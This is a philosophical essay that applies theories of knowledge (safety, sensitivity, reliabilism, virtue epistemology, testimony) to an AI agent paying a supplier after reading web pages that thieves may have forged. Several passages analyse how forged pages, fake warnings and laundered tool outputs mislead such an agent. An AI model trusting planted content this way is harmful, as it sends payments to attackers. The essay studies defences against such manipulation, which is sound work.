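We could widen safety further, as Pritchard's later work does, by counting every belief formed on the same basis, whatever it is about. But if the supplier's page could easily have been out of date about its opening hours, the agent would then not know the account number it read there, which seems too strict. Williamson counts only claims "close" to the one believed, and *Global Safety* objects that he never explains what makes claims close. One fairly clear criterion is that they are rival answers to the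 same question, although this leaves some choice about what the question was. Suppose Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. One card has the true statement that oranges are fruits, and the next has the false statement that America is a province of Australia. If Pat had a question, it was what she could learn from the cards, not anything about fruit, and believing every card is a bad way to answer it. An agent that believes everything on a page it was not looking for is in much the same position.

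Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, distinguishes a belief that is safely true from a believer who is safe from error. Piller imagines a brother who recognises an insult only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever he believes he has been insulted, he is right, and could not easily have been wrong. But he often makes mistakes, because he takes subtler insults for ordinary remarks. An agent that reports a forgery only when a page is full of spelling mistakes would have the same defect. Piller concludes that safety of belief has no place in epistemology, because an inquirer wants the right answer, whatever it is, and has no reason to want the world to match a belief already formed. This is a good objection to safety for a claim, but it mostly doesn't apply to safety for a question, because that doesn't hold the agent's answer fixed.

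The forged-but-true version, in which the forged page shows the right number, is harder to judge. If the forger would have copied whatever number was right, the belief is sensitive, because the page would have shown 9052 had the account ended in 9052. If the forger instead invented four digits that happened to match, the page would have shown 4417 regardless, so the belief is insensitive. In the copying case, the belief also adheres to the truth and is safe for the question, as long as the forger could not easily have swapped the number already.

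| Version | Sensitive | Adherent | Safe for the claim | Safe for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crowded | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Near miss | Yes | If the false page's being indexed is not a nearby possibility | Yes | If the false page's being indexed is not a nearby possibility |
| Idle attacker | Yes | If a forgery is not a nearby possibility | Yes | If a forgery is not a nearby possibility |
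| Forged but true | Yes, if the forger copies the right number | If the swap is not imminent | Yes | If the swap is not imminent |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives, as one example of true belief by luck, testimony that was meant to mislead but accidentally reported the truth. This forger reports the truth on purpose. For now, his page works like a photocopy, from which people can learn an account number. But the agent reasons from the false assumption that the supplier published the page, and neither sensitivity nor safety assesses the quality of a believer's reasons. The agent may well know the number here, although it doesn't know whose page it has read.

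Adherence and safety for the question give the same results throughout the table only because the agent always settles on some number. Suppose that in the crowded version it opened three pages and declined to name an account when they conflicted. It would then fail adherence, because in most nearby worlds it would have no belief about the number, but it would come much closer to satisfying safety, because it would seldom have a false belief. If a late payment costs the company less than a stolen one, the company should care more about safety than adherence.

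### Knowing the number without knowing that the page is genuine

Most philosophers accept closure, the principle that if someone knows p, knows that p entails q, and deduces q from p, then they know q. The sceptic's argument about brains in vats depends on this principle. Nozick agrees with the sceptic that we don't know we aren't brains in vats. If we were, we would still believe that we weren't, so the belief is insensitive. But he rejects closure, which lets him maintain that we know we have hands.

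His own example was that he was sitting on a chair in Jerusalem, from which it follows that he was not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri with scientists stimulating his brain. If he had not been on the chair, he would have been standing up, in bed or in a neighbouring town, and would have known he was not on it. If he had been in the tank, he would not have noticed. Sensitivity tests the two beliefs in different worlds, so the first can pass while the second fails.

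The same thing happens in the clean version of the payment case. The agent believes both of these:

p: This is the supplier's page, and it gives the account as ending in 4417.

q: This is the supplier's page.

If p were false, the supplier would most likely have a different number, since banks assign account numbers more or less arbitrarily. The page would then show that number, and the agent would not believe p, so p is sensitive. If q were false, somebody would have put up an imitation of the supplier's page, and the agent would still take it for the supplier's, so q is insensitive. If knowledge requires sensitivity, the agent can know p without knowing q, even though q is the first half of p.

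Comesaña observes that Nozick's definition allows this, and that even philosophers willing to reject closure in arguments about vats would not want to reject it here. Kripke gave an example involving barns. Suppose that nobody can paint the imitation barns red, and the one real barn is red. On Nozick's reading of the story, Henry's belief that the field contains a red barn is sensitive, but his belief that it contains a barn is not.

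There is some reason to accept Nozick's conclusion, though it sounds odd. Piller argues that evidence for a claim need not be evidence for everything the claim entails. In Dretske's zoo example, the animal's stripes are evidence that it is a zebra, but not that it isn't a painted mule. Likewise, the text of a page can be good evidence about the account number without being evidence that the page isn't a careful forgery.

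Safety generally preserves closure. In the clean version, no nearby world contains a forged page, so the agent's belief that the page is genuine is true in all nearby worlds and therefore safe. The agent can thus know both p and q. A defender of safety can hold, by the same reasoning, that people know they aren't brains in vats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as safety's main advantage over sensitivity.

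Suppose the company tells its agent to certify, before each payment, that the page it relied on is genuine. If sensitivity is necessary for knowledge, the agent should reply that the account ends in 4417 but that it doesn't know whether the page is a forgery. Keith DeRose called such sentences abominable conjunctions, and an accountant would be unlikely to release 20,000 pounds based on one. If safety is the right condition, the agent can truthfully certify the page in the clean version. But in the crowded version it would also certify a forgery if it opened one, so the accountant learns nothing from the certificate.

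The certificate provides no evidence, whichever theory is right. It would provide some if the agent made a check that came out differently for a forged page, such as asking the supplier through a channel the forger doesn't control. A good enough check would also make the agent's belief that the page is genuine sensitive. Rereading the page and reporting high confidence would not make it sensitive, because the agent would do the same with a forgery.

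### Counterexamples to sensitivity

Failures of closure made many philosophers suspicious of sensitivity, and examples of ordinary knowledge persuaded most of them to give it up. Sosa imagined a man who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would have believed it even if the bag had snagged. In a similar example from Jonathan Vogel, which Comesaña adapts, someone leaves a glass of iced water outside at noon on a July day in Tucson. Two hours later, indoors, they believe that the ice has melted. They would have believed this even if the ice had somehow not melted.

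An agent has many beliefs of this kind. When the payment tool reports success, the agent believes that the money will reach the supplier, and it would believe this even if the bank's computers were about to fail. The safety test allows that the agent knows the money will arrive, which is the more natural verdict, as long as such failures are rare enough to count as distant possibilities. A defender of sensitivity could reply that the agent knows only that the money will very probably arrive. But people would then have to give up most of their claims to know about the future, or about anything else they infer from how things usually go.

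Some beliefs also satisfy all of Nozick's conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. Neil Sinhababu and John Williams published an example in 2015. A man wakes from a nap at half past four and looks at his clock, which shows half past four. The clock has always been accurate, but its makers designed it to run backwards between four and five o'clock today. At four its hands jumped to five, and they have been moving back ever since, so during this hour they show the right time only at half past. The man's belief is sensitive, since at any other moment in the hour the clock would not have shown half past four. It adheres, since at half past four the clock reliably shows half past four. But he doesn't seem to know what time it is.

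Safety for the question handles this case easily, because he would have reached a false answer if he had woken a minute earlier. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017), by Fred Adams, John Barker and Murray Clarke, keeps sensitivity and counts a true belief as knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not obtain if the belief were false. They claim that this solves the backward clock case and restores closure. Williams (2018) defends the counterexample in reply.

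In the payment case, much depends on what we count as the agent's reason for believing that the page is genuine. If the reason is that the supplier's page shows 4417, the agent would not have that reason if the page were forged. If the reason is that its context contains text showing 4417, a forgery would give it the same reason. The first description makes it look easy to know that the page is genuine, but it relies on a fact that the agent cannot check.

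### Counterexamples to safety

Other philosophers have argued that people can know things they could easily have been wrong about. Comesaña described such a case in 2005. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and direct guests down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party. One of the guests nearly comes dressed as Michael but changes his mind. Judy sends him down the left-hand road, and he seems to know where the party is. If he had worn the costume, he would have believed the same thing on the same basis and been wrong, because the party would have moved. In another case, by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone knows that the water they are drinking is pure, although a lottery winner standing next to them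 would have poisoned it undetectably if she had lost.

Bogardus argues that these beliefs are safe after all, because the danger has passed by the time anyone forms them. He compares the believer to someone who finds a gas mask just in time as poisonous gas fills their house. That person was in danger a moment ago but can now breathe safely. Likewise, once the guest has left the costume at home, Judy's directions no longer risk misleading him.

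The near-miss version of the payment case, with its unindexed forgery, has the same form. If Bogardus is right, the agent's belief is safe, because the index was already fixed when the agent ran its search. But some past dangers still matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sally, who walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. She doesn't know that the shoes are red if the owner could easily have put out white ones that morning, even though the owner chose before she arrived. If past choices never counted, the nine forgeries would stop mattering as soon as the agent opened the tenth page. No one has a precise rule for how far back to look, so the near miss remains unsettled.

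Bogardus dismisses the earlier counterexamples and offers one in which the danger is still present. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office, next to a speck of radioactive material that will decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the decay, and reads the correct time from the working clock. Bogardus thinks she plainly knows that it is 8:22, although she could easily have arrived a little later and read the same time from a stopped clock. An agent that reads a supplier's genuine page seconds before a thief overwrites it would be in Smith's position.

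Defenders of safety usually answer by describing the method more narrowly. In a reply to the clock case quoted in *Global Safety*, Pritchard says we should keep Smith's actual basis for her belief fixed, which was a reliable and unaffected clock. She forms no false beliefs about the time in nearby worlds where she consults a clock in that condition. Williamson similarly treats drinking pure water and drinking water containing a tasteless poison as different bases for belief. On this approach, a method includes the state of the world around the believer, so a person can change methods without being able to tell.

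This reply defends safety against the clock example, but it makes the condition much easier to satisfy. *Global Safety* objects that Tom could say he consulted a working thermometer, and that he never goes wrong in nearby worlds where he consults that one. An agent in the crowded version could likewise be said to have used the method of reading the supplier's genuine page, which never gives a wrong number. The nine forgeries would then be irrelevant, and an agent that had a 90% chance of paying a thief would count as knowing where to send the money.

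The defender needs a reason to include the clock's good order in the method while leaving out the choice of thermometer. One natural suggestion is that the method includes whatever the believer regularly relies on. Smith reads the same clock every morning, so reading that clock is her method. Tom has no such history with the thermometer he happened to pick. This suggestion also works well for AI agents. An agent that always goes to an address the company has stored for the supplier is relying on that site, while one that opens a search result is relying on its choice among the results. A less promising suggestion is that the believer's intentions determine the method, so that someone who means to consult a genuine source, and does, has used the method of consulting a genuine source. The problem is that every agent means to avoid forgeries, and this intention doesn't make it likely to succeed.

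Sosa, by contrast, stopped treating safety as a requirement for knowledge and focused on the believer's competence. He thought that someone looking at a red surface in white light could know it was red, even if a prankster might just as easily have shown them a white surface in red light.

### Tracking as a matter of probability

Sherrilyn Roush kept the idea that knowledge tracks the truth but replaced Nozick's conditionals with probabilities, in *Tracking Truth* (2005). In outline, a true belief in p tracks the truth if both of these probabilities exceed some high threshold s:

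P(¬B(p) | ¬p) > s

P(B(p) | p) > s

The bar means "given that". The first line corresponds to sensitivity and the second to adherence. We now consider all the ways p could be false, weighted by how likely they are, instead of only the nearest world where p is false.

Roush also restores closure by adding it to the definition of knowledge. On her view, Piller reports, a person knows something either by tracking it or by inferring it from something else they know. In the clean version, an agent that knows the account ends in 4417 can therefore come to know by inference that the page giving 4417 is right about the number. This is a strange sort of knowledge, since the agent's only evidence that the page is right is the page itself, and it would draw the same inference from a forgery.

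We can calculate probabilities for the crowded version. Suppose that all 10,000 four-digit endings are equally likely before the search, and that the agent opens one of the ten pages at random. The genuine page shows the right ending, and each forgery shows a wrong one chosen at random.

If the account does end in 4417, the agent believes this only when it opens the genuine page:

P(B | 4417 is right) = 1/10

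If the account ends in something else, the agent believes 4417 only when it opens a forgery and that forgery happens to show 4417:

P(B | 4417 is wrong) = 9/10 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.00009

The probability corresponding to sensitivity is therefore about 0.99991, which would satisfy almost any threshold. The probability corresponding to adherence is 0.1, so the belief doesn't track the truth. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that 4417 is right, given that the agent believes it, is

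(1/10,000 × 1/10) ÷ (1/10,000 × 1/10 + 9,999/10,000 × 9/10 × 1/9,999) = 1/10

Sensitivity is so high because there are thousands of wrong numbers and the agent was unlikely to arrive at this one. Piller mentions the same problem in medical testing, where a test for a rare disease is useful only if its false alarms are even rarer than the disease. A false-alarm rate of 9 in 100,000 is low, but it is only slightly lower than the share of accounts that end in 4417, which is 1 in 10,000.

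The last figure, the probability that a claim is true given that the agent believes it, is the natural counterpart of safety. It shows that the agent is poorly placed, without restating the safety condition to apply to a question. The supplier's number hardly varies between nearby worlds, so a belief in 4417 is always true in them. The calculation instead covers every number the supplier might have had, as an accountant who doesn't yet know the number must. If the agent handled a thousand invoices in these conditions, it would send about nine hundred payments to thieves.

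## Reliabilism and virtue epistemology: judging the process or the agent's competence

Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. By this standard, an agent whose method of finding account numbers sends 900 of every 1,000 payments to thieves has unjustified beliefs about those numbers, even in the 100 cases where the money arrives. In virtue epistemology, which developed from reliabilism, the question is whether the believer got the right answer through its own competence.

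### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, compared ways of forming beliefs that we approve of, such as looking closely and reasoning well, with ways we disapprove of, such as guesswork and wishful thinking. The latter often lead to error. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. He didn't specify exactly how reliable the process must be, because he thought the everyday idea of justification isn't that precise.

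The believer doesn't have to know the process is reliable. If looking up account numbers on the web usually gives the right ones, the agent's belief that the account ends in 4417 is justified, even though nothing in its context proves the web is trustworthy. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, points out that this answers a sceptic who claims that beliefs about the outside world would be unjustified whatever the world was like. This answer doesn't show that any particular process is reliable.

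Reasoning needs a separate rule, since flawless arithmetic on a false figure gives a false total. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if it usually produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones. A conclusion is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were themselves justified. Agents often reason in long chains of steps, and Goldman concedes in a note that a series of fairly reliable steps may be very unreliable as a whole. If an agent takes twenty steps, each right 95% of the time, and any one mistake ruins the result, it will succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If 95% is good enough for each step, Goldman's rules still count the result as justified. He defends this by saying that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which took shape before anyone noticed this problem. A company that gives its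 agent twenty-step tasks would do better to measure the reliability of the whole chain.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. In Goldman's example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones ignores them. His memory is a reliable process, but his beliefs about that year no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief if they had used it as well. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought through what his parents told him, which would have led him to stop trusting those memories.

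Suppose the invoice in the agent's context mentions that criminals have been copying the supplier's website. An agent that ignores this and believes the first page it opens is like Jones, even if the page is genuine. But Goldman meant the condition to cover only the use of evidence the believer already has. He thought a belief could be justified even if further investigation would have overturned it. So an agent that could have asked the supplier to confirm the number but didn't may still have a justified belief.

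Beddor gives two kinds of counterexample to Goldman's condition. In the first, Dina sees a red sculpture in a gallery. A staff member tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lamps, but the curator then tells her that the staff member is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina is again justified in believing that the sculpture is red. Yet Goldman's condition still counts her belief as defeated, because she could have relied on the staff member, who is generally reliable, and that would have changed her mind. In the second, Harry sees a tree in good light. He is very good at predicting what a certain sceptical philosopher would advise, and he would have suspended judgement if he had thought about that advice. The condition therefore counts his belief as defeated, even though he had no reason to think about the advice. An alternative process seems to matter only if the believer ought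 to have used it, and reliabilists then have to explain this "ought" in terms of reliability.

An attacker can also forge defeaters. Jones lost his justification for accurate memories because of a lie. A thief could likewise publish a false notice that hackers have taken over the supplier's real website. An agent that took proper account of the notice would lose its justified belief in the right number.

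An agent whose developer warns it in the system prompt that anything on the web may be a forgery learns only that its process is imperfect, which is true of nearly every process that Goldman counts as reliable. Jones and Dina were told something more specific. Jones's parents told him that almost all his memories of one period were false, and the member of staff told Dina about one particular sculpture. If the developer's general warning were a defeater, the agent would never be justified in believing a web page.

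Beddor discusses the suggestion that someone who ignores a warning has switched to a different process. After the conversation in the gallery, Dina is using her eyes while disregarding testimony against them, which may be much less reliable than just using her eyes. By this test, a standing warning makes no difference. The agent sees it before every page, genuine or forged, so the pages it believes despite the warning are false just as often as before. A warning that appears mainly when something is wrong, for instance when a supplier's web address has just changed, is a defeater, because an agent that disregards such warnings will make many more mistakes. A standing warning would also be a defeater if the stated odds of forgery were high enough. If the developer warned that most pages stating bank details are forgeries, the agent would lose its justification for believing the account number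 but could go on believing the supplier's opening hours.

### Which process did the agent use?

The agent's lookup belongs to many kinds of process at once, and these can differ greatly in reliability. Here is an invented record of 10,000 lookups:

| Description of the process | Lookups | True beliefs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| Reading web pages that state bank details | 250 | 150 | 60% |
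| Reading such pages at an address the company has stored | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| Reading such pages after finding them through a search | 150 | 51 | 34% |

An agent that searches for the supplier's account and reads 4417 has used a process that is 98%, 60% or 34% reliable, depending on how we describe it. This is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used to argue against reliabilism in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* presents it as a dilemma. If the description fits only this lookup, the process is 100% reliable when the belief is true and 0% when it is false, so every true belief is justified. If the description covers all reading, a careful lookup and a careless one give equally justified beliefs.

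Goldman suggested that the description of a process should not mention what the beliefs are about. Otherwise, believing whatever the Pope asserts could count as a separate process, and it would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. Under this rule, "web pages that state bank details" is not an allowed description, and the agent's reliability is 98%. But forgers choose their targets by subject, because a false account number is worth more to them than false opening hours, so the rule would hide the risk the company most needs to know about.

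Other philosophers have looked to psychology for a rule for identifying the process. Beddor describes a study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For twelve of the sixteen prompts, more than half the participants used the same verb. If ordinary speech determines the process, the agent "looked it up online", which again suggests 98%. Jack Lyons would instead identify the process by the algorithm that produced the belief and the psychological variables that affected it, such as attention. But a model can read a genuine page and a forgery with the same algorithm and in the same state. The difference between 98% and 60% depends on who writes the pages, so a description of the model's internal workings would not reveal it.

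James Beebe proposed dividing a process into narrower ones until no further division makes a statistical difference to reliability. This takes us from 98% to 60% and then to 34%, but it also requires dividing by whether the page is a forgery. That division makes the biggest difference of all, and it leaves every process close to 100% or 0% reliable.

We could allow only divisions that the agent can recognise before it pays. That would give 34%, the figure an accountant would want before releasing the money. Someone comparing web research with telephone research might reasonably want 98%. The idea of reliability favours neither purpose, which is why a neutral rule is so hard to find. According to *Reliabilism* (Olsson, 2016), Mark Heller accepts this and argues that the evaluator's context determines which process the word "reliable" refers to. The company can accept that answer, although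 the same belief may then count as justified in one conversation and unjustified in another. All these figures are also averages, and an attacker can choose the occasions on which the agent does worst.

### An agent that reasons well and is deceived

Imagine someone whose experiences and habits of thought are exactly like yours, except that a demon produces all the experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the difficulty this makes for reliabilism:

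1. Your deceived counterpart is no less justified than you are.
2. The processes that produce your counterpart's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is unreliable.

Two copies of the paying agent could be in this position if one works on a web without forgeries and a thief controls everything the other reads. Both read the same text, compare the same details and look for the same signs of fraud, but the deceived copy pays the thief. Simple reliabilism implies that only the other copy had a justified belief. A company that has lost 20,000 pounds may want to know whether that judgement of its agent is fair.

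Some reliabilists accept the judgement but add that the deceived believer is blameless. Beddor compares the believer to a driver doing 61 in a 60 zone whose speedometer has just failed and shows 59. The driver has broken the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that an excuse is enough, because someone who seems to be sipping coffee should surely believe that they are, and it would be odd for them to suspend judgement. This doubt has less force in the payment case, where the agent can sensibly leave the question open and ask the supplier.

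A better objection is that too many agents count as blameless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Audi's point that a brainwashed person may also be blameless, although a careful reasoner deceived by a demon deserves more credit. Similarly, an agent whose developers trained it to believe every page is not to blame for being credulous, but investigators should still distinguish it from an agent that checked everything it could.

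Another reply is to judge a process by how it performs in better conditions. Goldman considered counting only environments that nobody has manipulated. Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña call a belief apt-justified if it is formed in a way that is reliable in the believer's actual surroundings, and adroit-justified if it is formed in a way that would be reliable if those surroundings were not so hostile. The deceived agent's belief is adroit-justified, but so is the credulous agent's, because believing every page would work very well on a web without forgers. The company knew about forgers when it gave the agent access to the web, so the agent's job included coping with ordinary forgeries.

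After an attack, it would be more useful to ask what a careful agent would have done with the same context. If a careful agent would have noticed the forgery, the company should improve the model. If not, better reasoning won't prevent the next theft, and the company must change what the agent reads or give it another way to check. This is true even if the agent's belief was in some sense justified, because the process is still unreliable where the agent works.

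### Competence and luck

Sosa's virtue epistemology gives the believer a larger role than reliabilism does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a basketball example. An unskilled player may sink a lucky shot, and a skilled player's shot may go in only because a defender deflects it. Neither shot goes in because of the player's skill. Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. He calls apt belief animal knowledge, which is a basic kind of knowledge.

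In the crowded version of the payment case, nothing alters the number between the genuine page and the agent's belief, so the belief seems apt. This agrees with Sosa's verdict on the red surface and the prankster. But whether the belief is apt depends on which competence we expect of the agent. The agent is good at reading numbers off pages but bad at finding the supplier's number, since in these conditions it would fail nine times in ten. An archer who picks one of ten targets at random and hits it deserves credit for the shot, but not for picking the target with the prize behind it. The company asked for the supplier's number, and by that standard the agent was mostly lucky. Virtue epistemologists therefore have their own generality problem, because they must decide how to describe the competence.

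Sosa also recognises reflective knowledge, which requires an understanding of how one's belief came about. The agent could explain that it read the supplier's page, but it would have given the same explanation after reading a forgery. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such explanations. In its experiments on optimising compilers and tuning learning systems, language models often chose actions that worked but misidentified why they worked. Successful actions were more common than correct explanations by 31 percentage points when the causes were hard to observe, but less common by 30 points when the causes were easy to observe. These tasks differ greatly from looking up an account number, but the results suggest that a model's account of its own success is weak evidence that it succeeded through competence.

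Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that knowledge has two separate requirements. The belief must be safe, so that its truth isn't a matter of luck, and it must be the product of the believer's cognitive ability. A belief can meet the first requirement without the second. Suppose the agent makes up the last four digits of a supplier's account number, and a bank clerk immediately gives the supplier an account ending in those digits. If the clerk reliably does this, the agent could not easily have been wrong, but it has shown no ability to find account numbers.

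In the crowded version, the agent uses its ability, but its belief is not safe. *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2020) compares two archery cases. In the first, a dog catches a well-aimed arrow in the air and carries it to the target, so the hit is not the archer's achievement. In the second, the dog leaps and just misses, and the hit is the archer's achievement even though it nearly didn't happen. The nine forgeries are like the dog that misses. On Pritchard's view, the agent's true belief is an achievement but not knowledge, because it could easily have been false. Carter rejects the safety requirement and defends the simpler view that knowledge is truth through ability.

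Pritchard's later version replaces luck with risk. A true belief is lucky if it could easily have failed to occur, even if the person would then have formed no belief at all. Pritchard imagines someone who remembers the date of the Battle of Hastings well but whose confidence fluctuates, so that they might easily have doubted their memory. This person surely still knows the date. Pritchard therefore holds that the risk knowledge must exclude is specifically that of false belief, and counts every false belief that the same basis could easily have produced. As under safety for the question, the nine forgeries count against the agent, and declining to answer does not.

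This version also lets us consider other dangers, such as failing to reach an answer in time, when we assess an inquiry rather than a belief. The company can weigh that danger when deciding how its agent should investigate, without changing the standard for knowledge.

### Bootstrapping

Reliabilists hold that a person can learn from a source without first establishing that it is reliable. Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen argued that this makes it too easy to find out which sources are reliable. In Cohen's example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with good colour vision sees that a table is red, notes that it looks red to them, and concludes that their vision worked correctly this time. They repeat this until they have a long record of success, without ever checking a colour in any other way.

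An agent could do the same with a search tool. The tool returns 4417, so the agent believes that the account ends in 4417 and then records that the tool was right. After a thousand lookups, the agent has recorded a thousand correct answers. If all the lookups took place under the conditions of the crowded version, about nine hundred of those answers were wrong.

It is hard to say which step was the mistake. If a person had to know that a source was reliable before learning anything from it, they would need a second source to check the first, then a third to check the second, and they could never begin. A reliabilist can reply that bootstrapping is a useless process for assessing tools, since it rates every tool as perfectly reliable. That seems right, but it depends on describing the process broadly, as bootstrapping with any tool, because bootstrapping with a good tool always gives the right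 verdict. In practice, the company can avoid the problem by comparing the tool's answers with independent evidence, such as suppliers' reports of which payments reached them.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe a related fault in the software around agents. Suppose a developer adds a "supplier verification" tool that only prompts a second language model to judge whether the account number looks right. If the second model answers yes, the software adds that answer to the agent's context as a tool result, just as it would a bank record, and the agent treats the number as verified.

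Romanchuk and Bondar define the warrant of a claim P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations that support P, and I is the set of rules by which P follows from them. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule independently shown to be correct. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted claim goes into a tool and comes out strongly warranted without any such step. The proposed remedy is to sort tools into three classes.

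| Class | What the tool returns | May the result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The state of the outside world, as with a sensor or a database query | Yes |
| Computation | A fixed transformation of existing observations, such as sorting | Yes |
| Generator | New claims, such as a language model's output | No |

They argue that common agent software ignores these differences, and that circular justification is then unavoidable. Their theorem of inevitable self-licensing has three assumptions:

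1. The software treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as interchangeable propositions of one type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each claim a status, which determines whether the agent may assert it, and claims written by language models can influence that status.

In the proof, the agent sends a claim p₁ to a tool containing a second model, which returns p₂. p₂ counts as an observation under the second assumption and helps determine the status of p₁ under the third. Claims from a single kind of process are therefore used to justify one another. Romanchuk and Bondar add that a better second model would not help, because it would still produce claims instead of observations. They restrict the theorem to software that meets the assumptions, and say that developers can avoid the problem by labelling tools and keeping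 generators' outputs out of the observations.

The proof doesn't quite establish circularity. An argument is circular if it relies on its own conclusion, and two claims can be of the same type without either relying on the other. When one accountant checks another's figures, both produce judgements, but the check is useful if the second accountant works from the original receipts. Likewise, a second model that is given only the number and the forged page adds very little, while one that can consult the company's old invoices may detect the fraud. The proof does show that software without labels can't distinguish a worthless second opinion from a bank record, which is a serious defect.

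It is also doubtful that a model's output never counts as evidence about the world. Suppose that 2% of pages are forgeries, and that in tests a model flags 90% of forgeries and 5% of genuine pages. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged page is a forgery is

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The flag raises the probability from 2% to 27%, so ignoring it would be foolish. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude such outputs because a model generates them by chance instead of following a validated rule. Medical tests also make random errors, and doctors use them because trials have measured how often they err. For a reliabilist, a model with a measured error rate should be treated the same way, and a lower error rate makes its outputs better evidence.

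The observer class has the opposite fault of admitting too much. A database query returns only what the database contains, not, as Romanchuk and Bondar hold, the actual state of the outside world. If a thief has changed the supplier's record to 9052, the query will return 9052, and software that trusts observers will treat the thief's number as an observation. The number gains standing by passing through a tool, without any new evidence that it is correct, which is what Romanchuk and Bondar mean by laundering. Gettier cases also remain possible, although they claim that separating the classes excludes the conditions for them. If the thief had typed four digits that happened to be right, the agent's belief would have excellent official warrant but be true only by luck.

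A web browser is even harder to classify. It observes the page and may accurately report that the page gives 4417 as the last digits of the supplier's account number. But that claim comes from whoever wrote the page, and a label on the browser can't show whether that person was telling the truth.

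## Testimony: when an agent may take a source's word

A browser can display a page accurately, but the agent must still decide whether to believe its author. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean learning from someone else's word, whether the speaker is a witness in court or a stranger giving directions. Most people know their date of birth only by testimony. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that much of the philosophical debate assumes people can learn this way and concerns how and when they do.

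### Reasons to trust a speaker

David Hume held that we believe reports because experience has shown that they tend to match the facts, just as we expect fire where we see smoke because experience has shown that the two go together. Reductionists follow Hume, holding that a listener remembers how similar statements have turned out and infers that the new one is probably true.

Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Nobody could collect it without relying on other people's word, since no one has time to check a fair sample of history, medicine and geography in person. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that this project is hopeless, and defends a local version that requires evidence only about this speaker on this occasion. For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy with respect to a statement that P if two things are true:

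1. The speaker is sincere, meaning that they believe what they are saying.
2. The speaker is competent, meaning that if they were sincerely to assert P on this occasion, P would be true.

Fricker rejects the idea that listeners may presume a speaker is sincere and competent without any assessment, calling it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In her view, listeners should stay alert for signs of deceit or error, but they needn't vet everyone they meet. If they notice no such signs, they may take the speaker to be sincere. They may also take the speaker to be competent about everyday matters, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast, but not about subjects on which people are often wrong.

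A supplier's knowledge of its own account number is surely an everyday matter. If the supplier wrote the page, the number is almost certainly right, so the agent needs evidence about who wrote it. Fricker's listeners can usually judge a speaker's tone and manner in person. An agent reading a page can't do this, and a thief can copy the supplier's logo and layout exactly. Fricker allows listeners to presume sincerity only because nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. That isn't true of pages in the crowded version, where nine out of ten are forgeries. By Fricker's standard, an agent that believes the first page it finds is gullible even in the clean version, where nobody has forged anything. An agent that goes to the web address printed in a signed contract has evidence about who wrote the page, and may believe what it reads there.

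Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, objects that watching speakers for signs of deceit works no better than trusting them blindly, according to research on lie detection. In a 2006 review, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people in experiments correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Suppose that 2% of statements are lies. If a listener believes everything, 98% of their beliefs are true. If they believe only the statements that seem honest, at those detection rates about 98.3% of their beliefs are true, but they reject 39% of the truths. If 90% of statements are lies, as in the crowded version, the same check raises the share of true beliefs from 10% to about 11%.

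This is a serious problem for monitoring a speaker's manner, but Fricker's requirement can survive it. Knowing that an address came from a signed contract gives an agent a different sort of evidence from a page's honest appearance, and a thief would find that evidence much harder to imitate.

### A right to trust without evidence

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that trust in testimony needs no more support than trust in our senses. He held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Non-reductionists agree with Reid that listeners may believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to.

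The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives two cases that favour this view. Three-year-olds seem to learn from their parents, although they haven't lived long enough to gather evidence that their parents are reliable. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger or the country.

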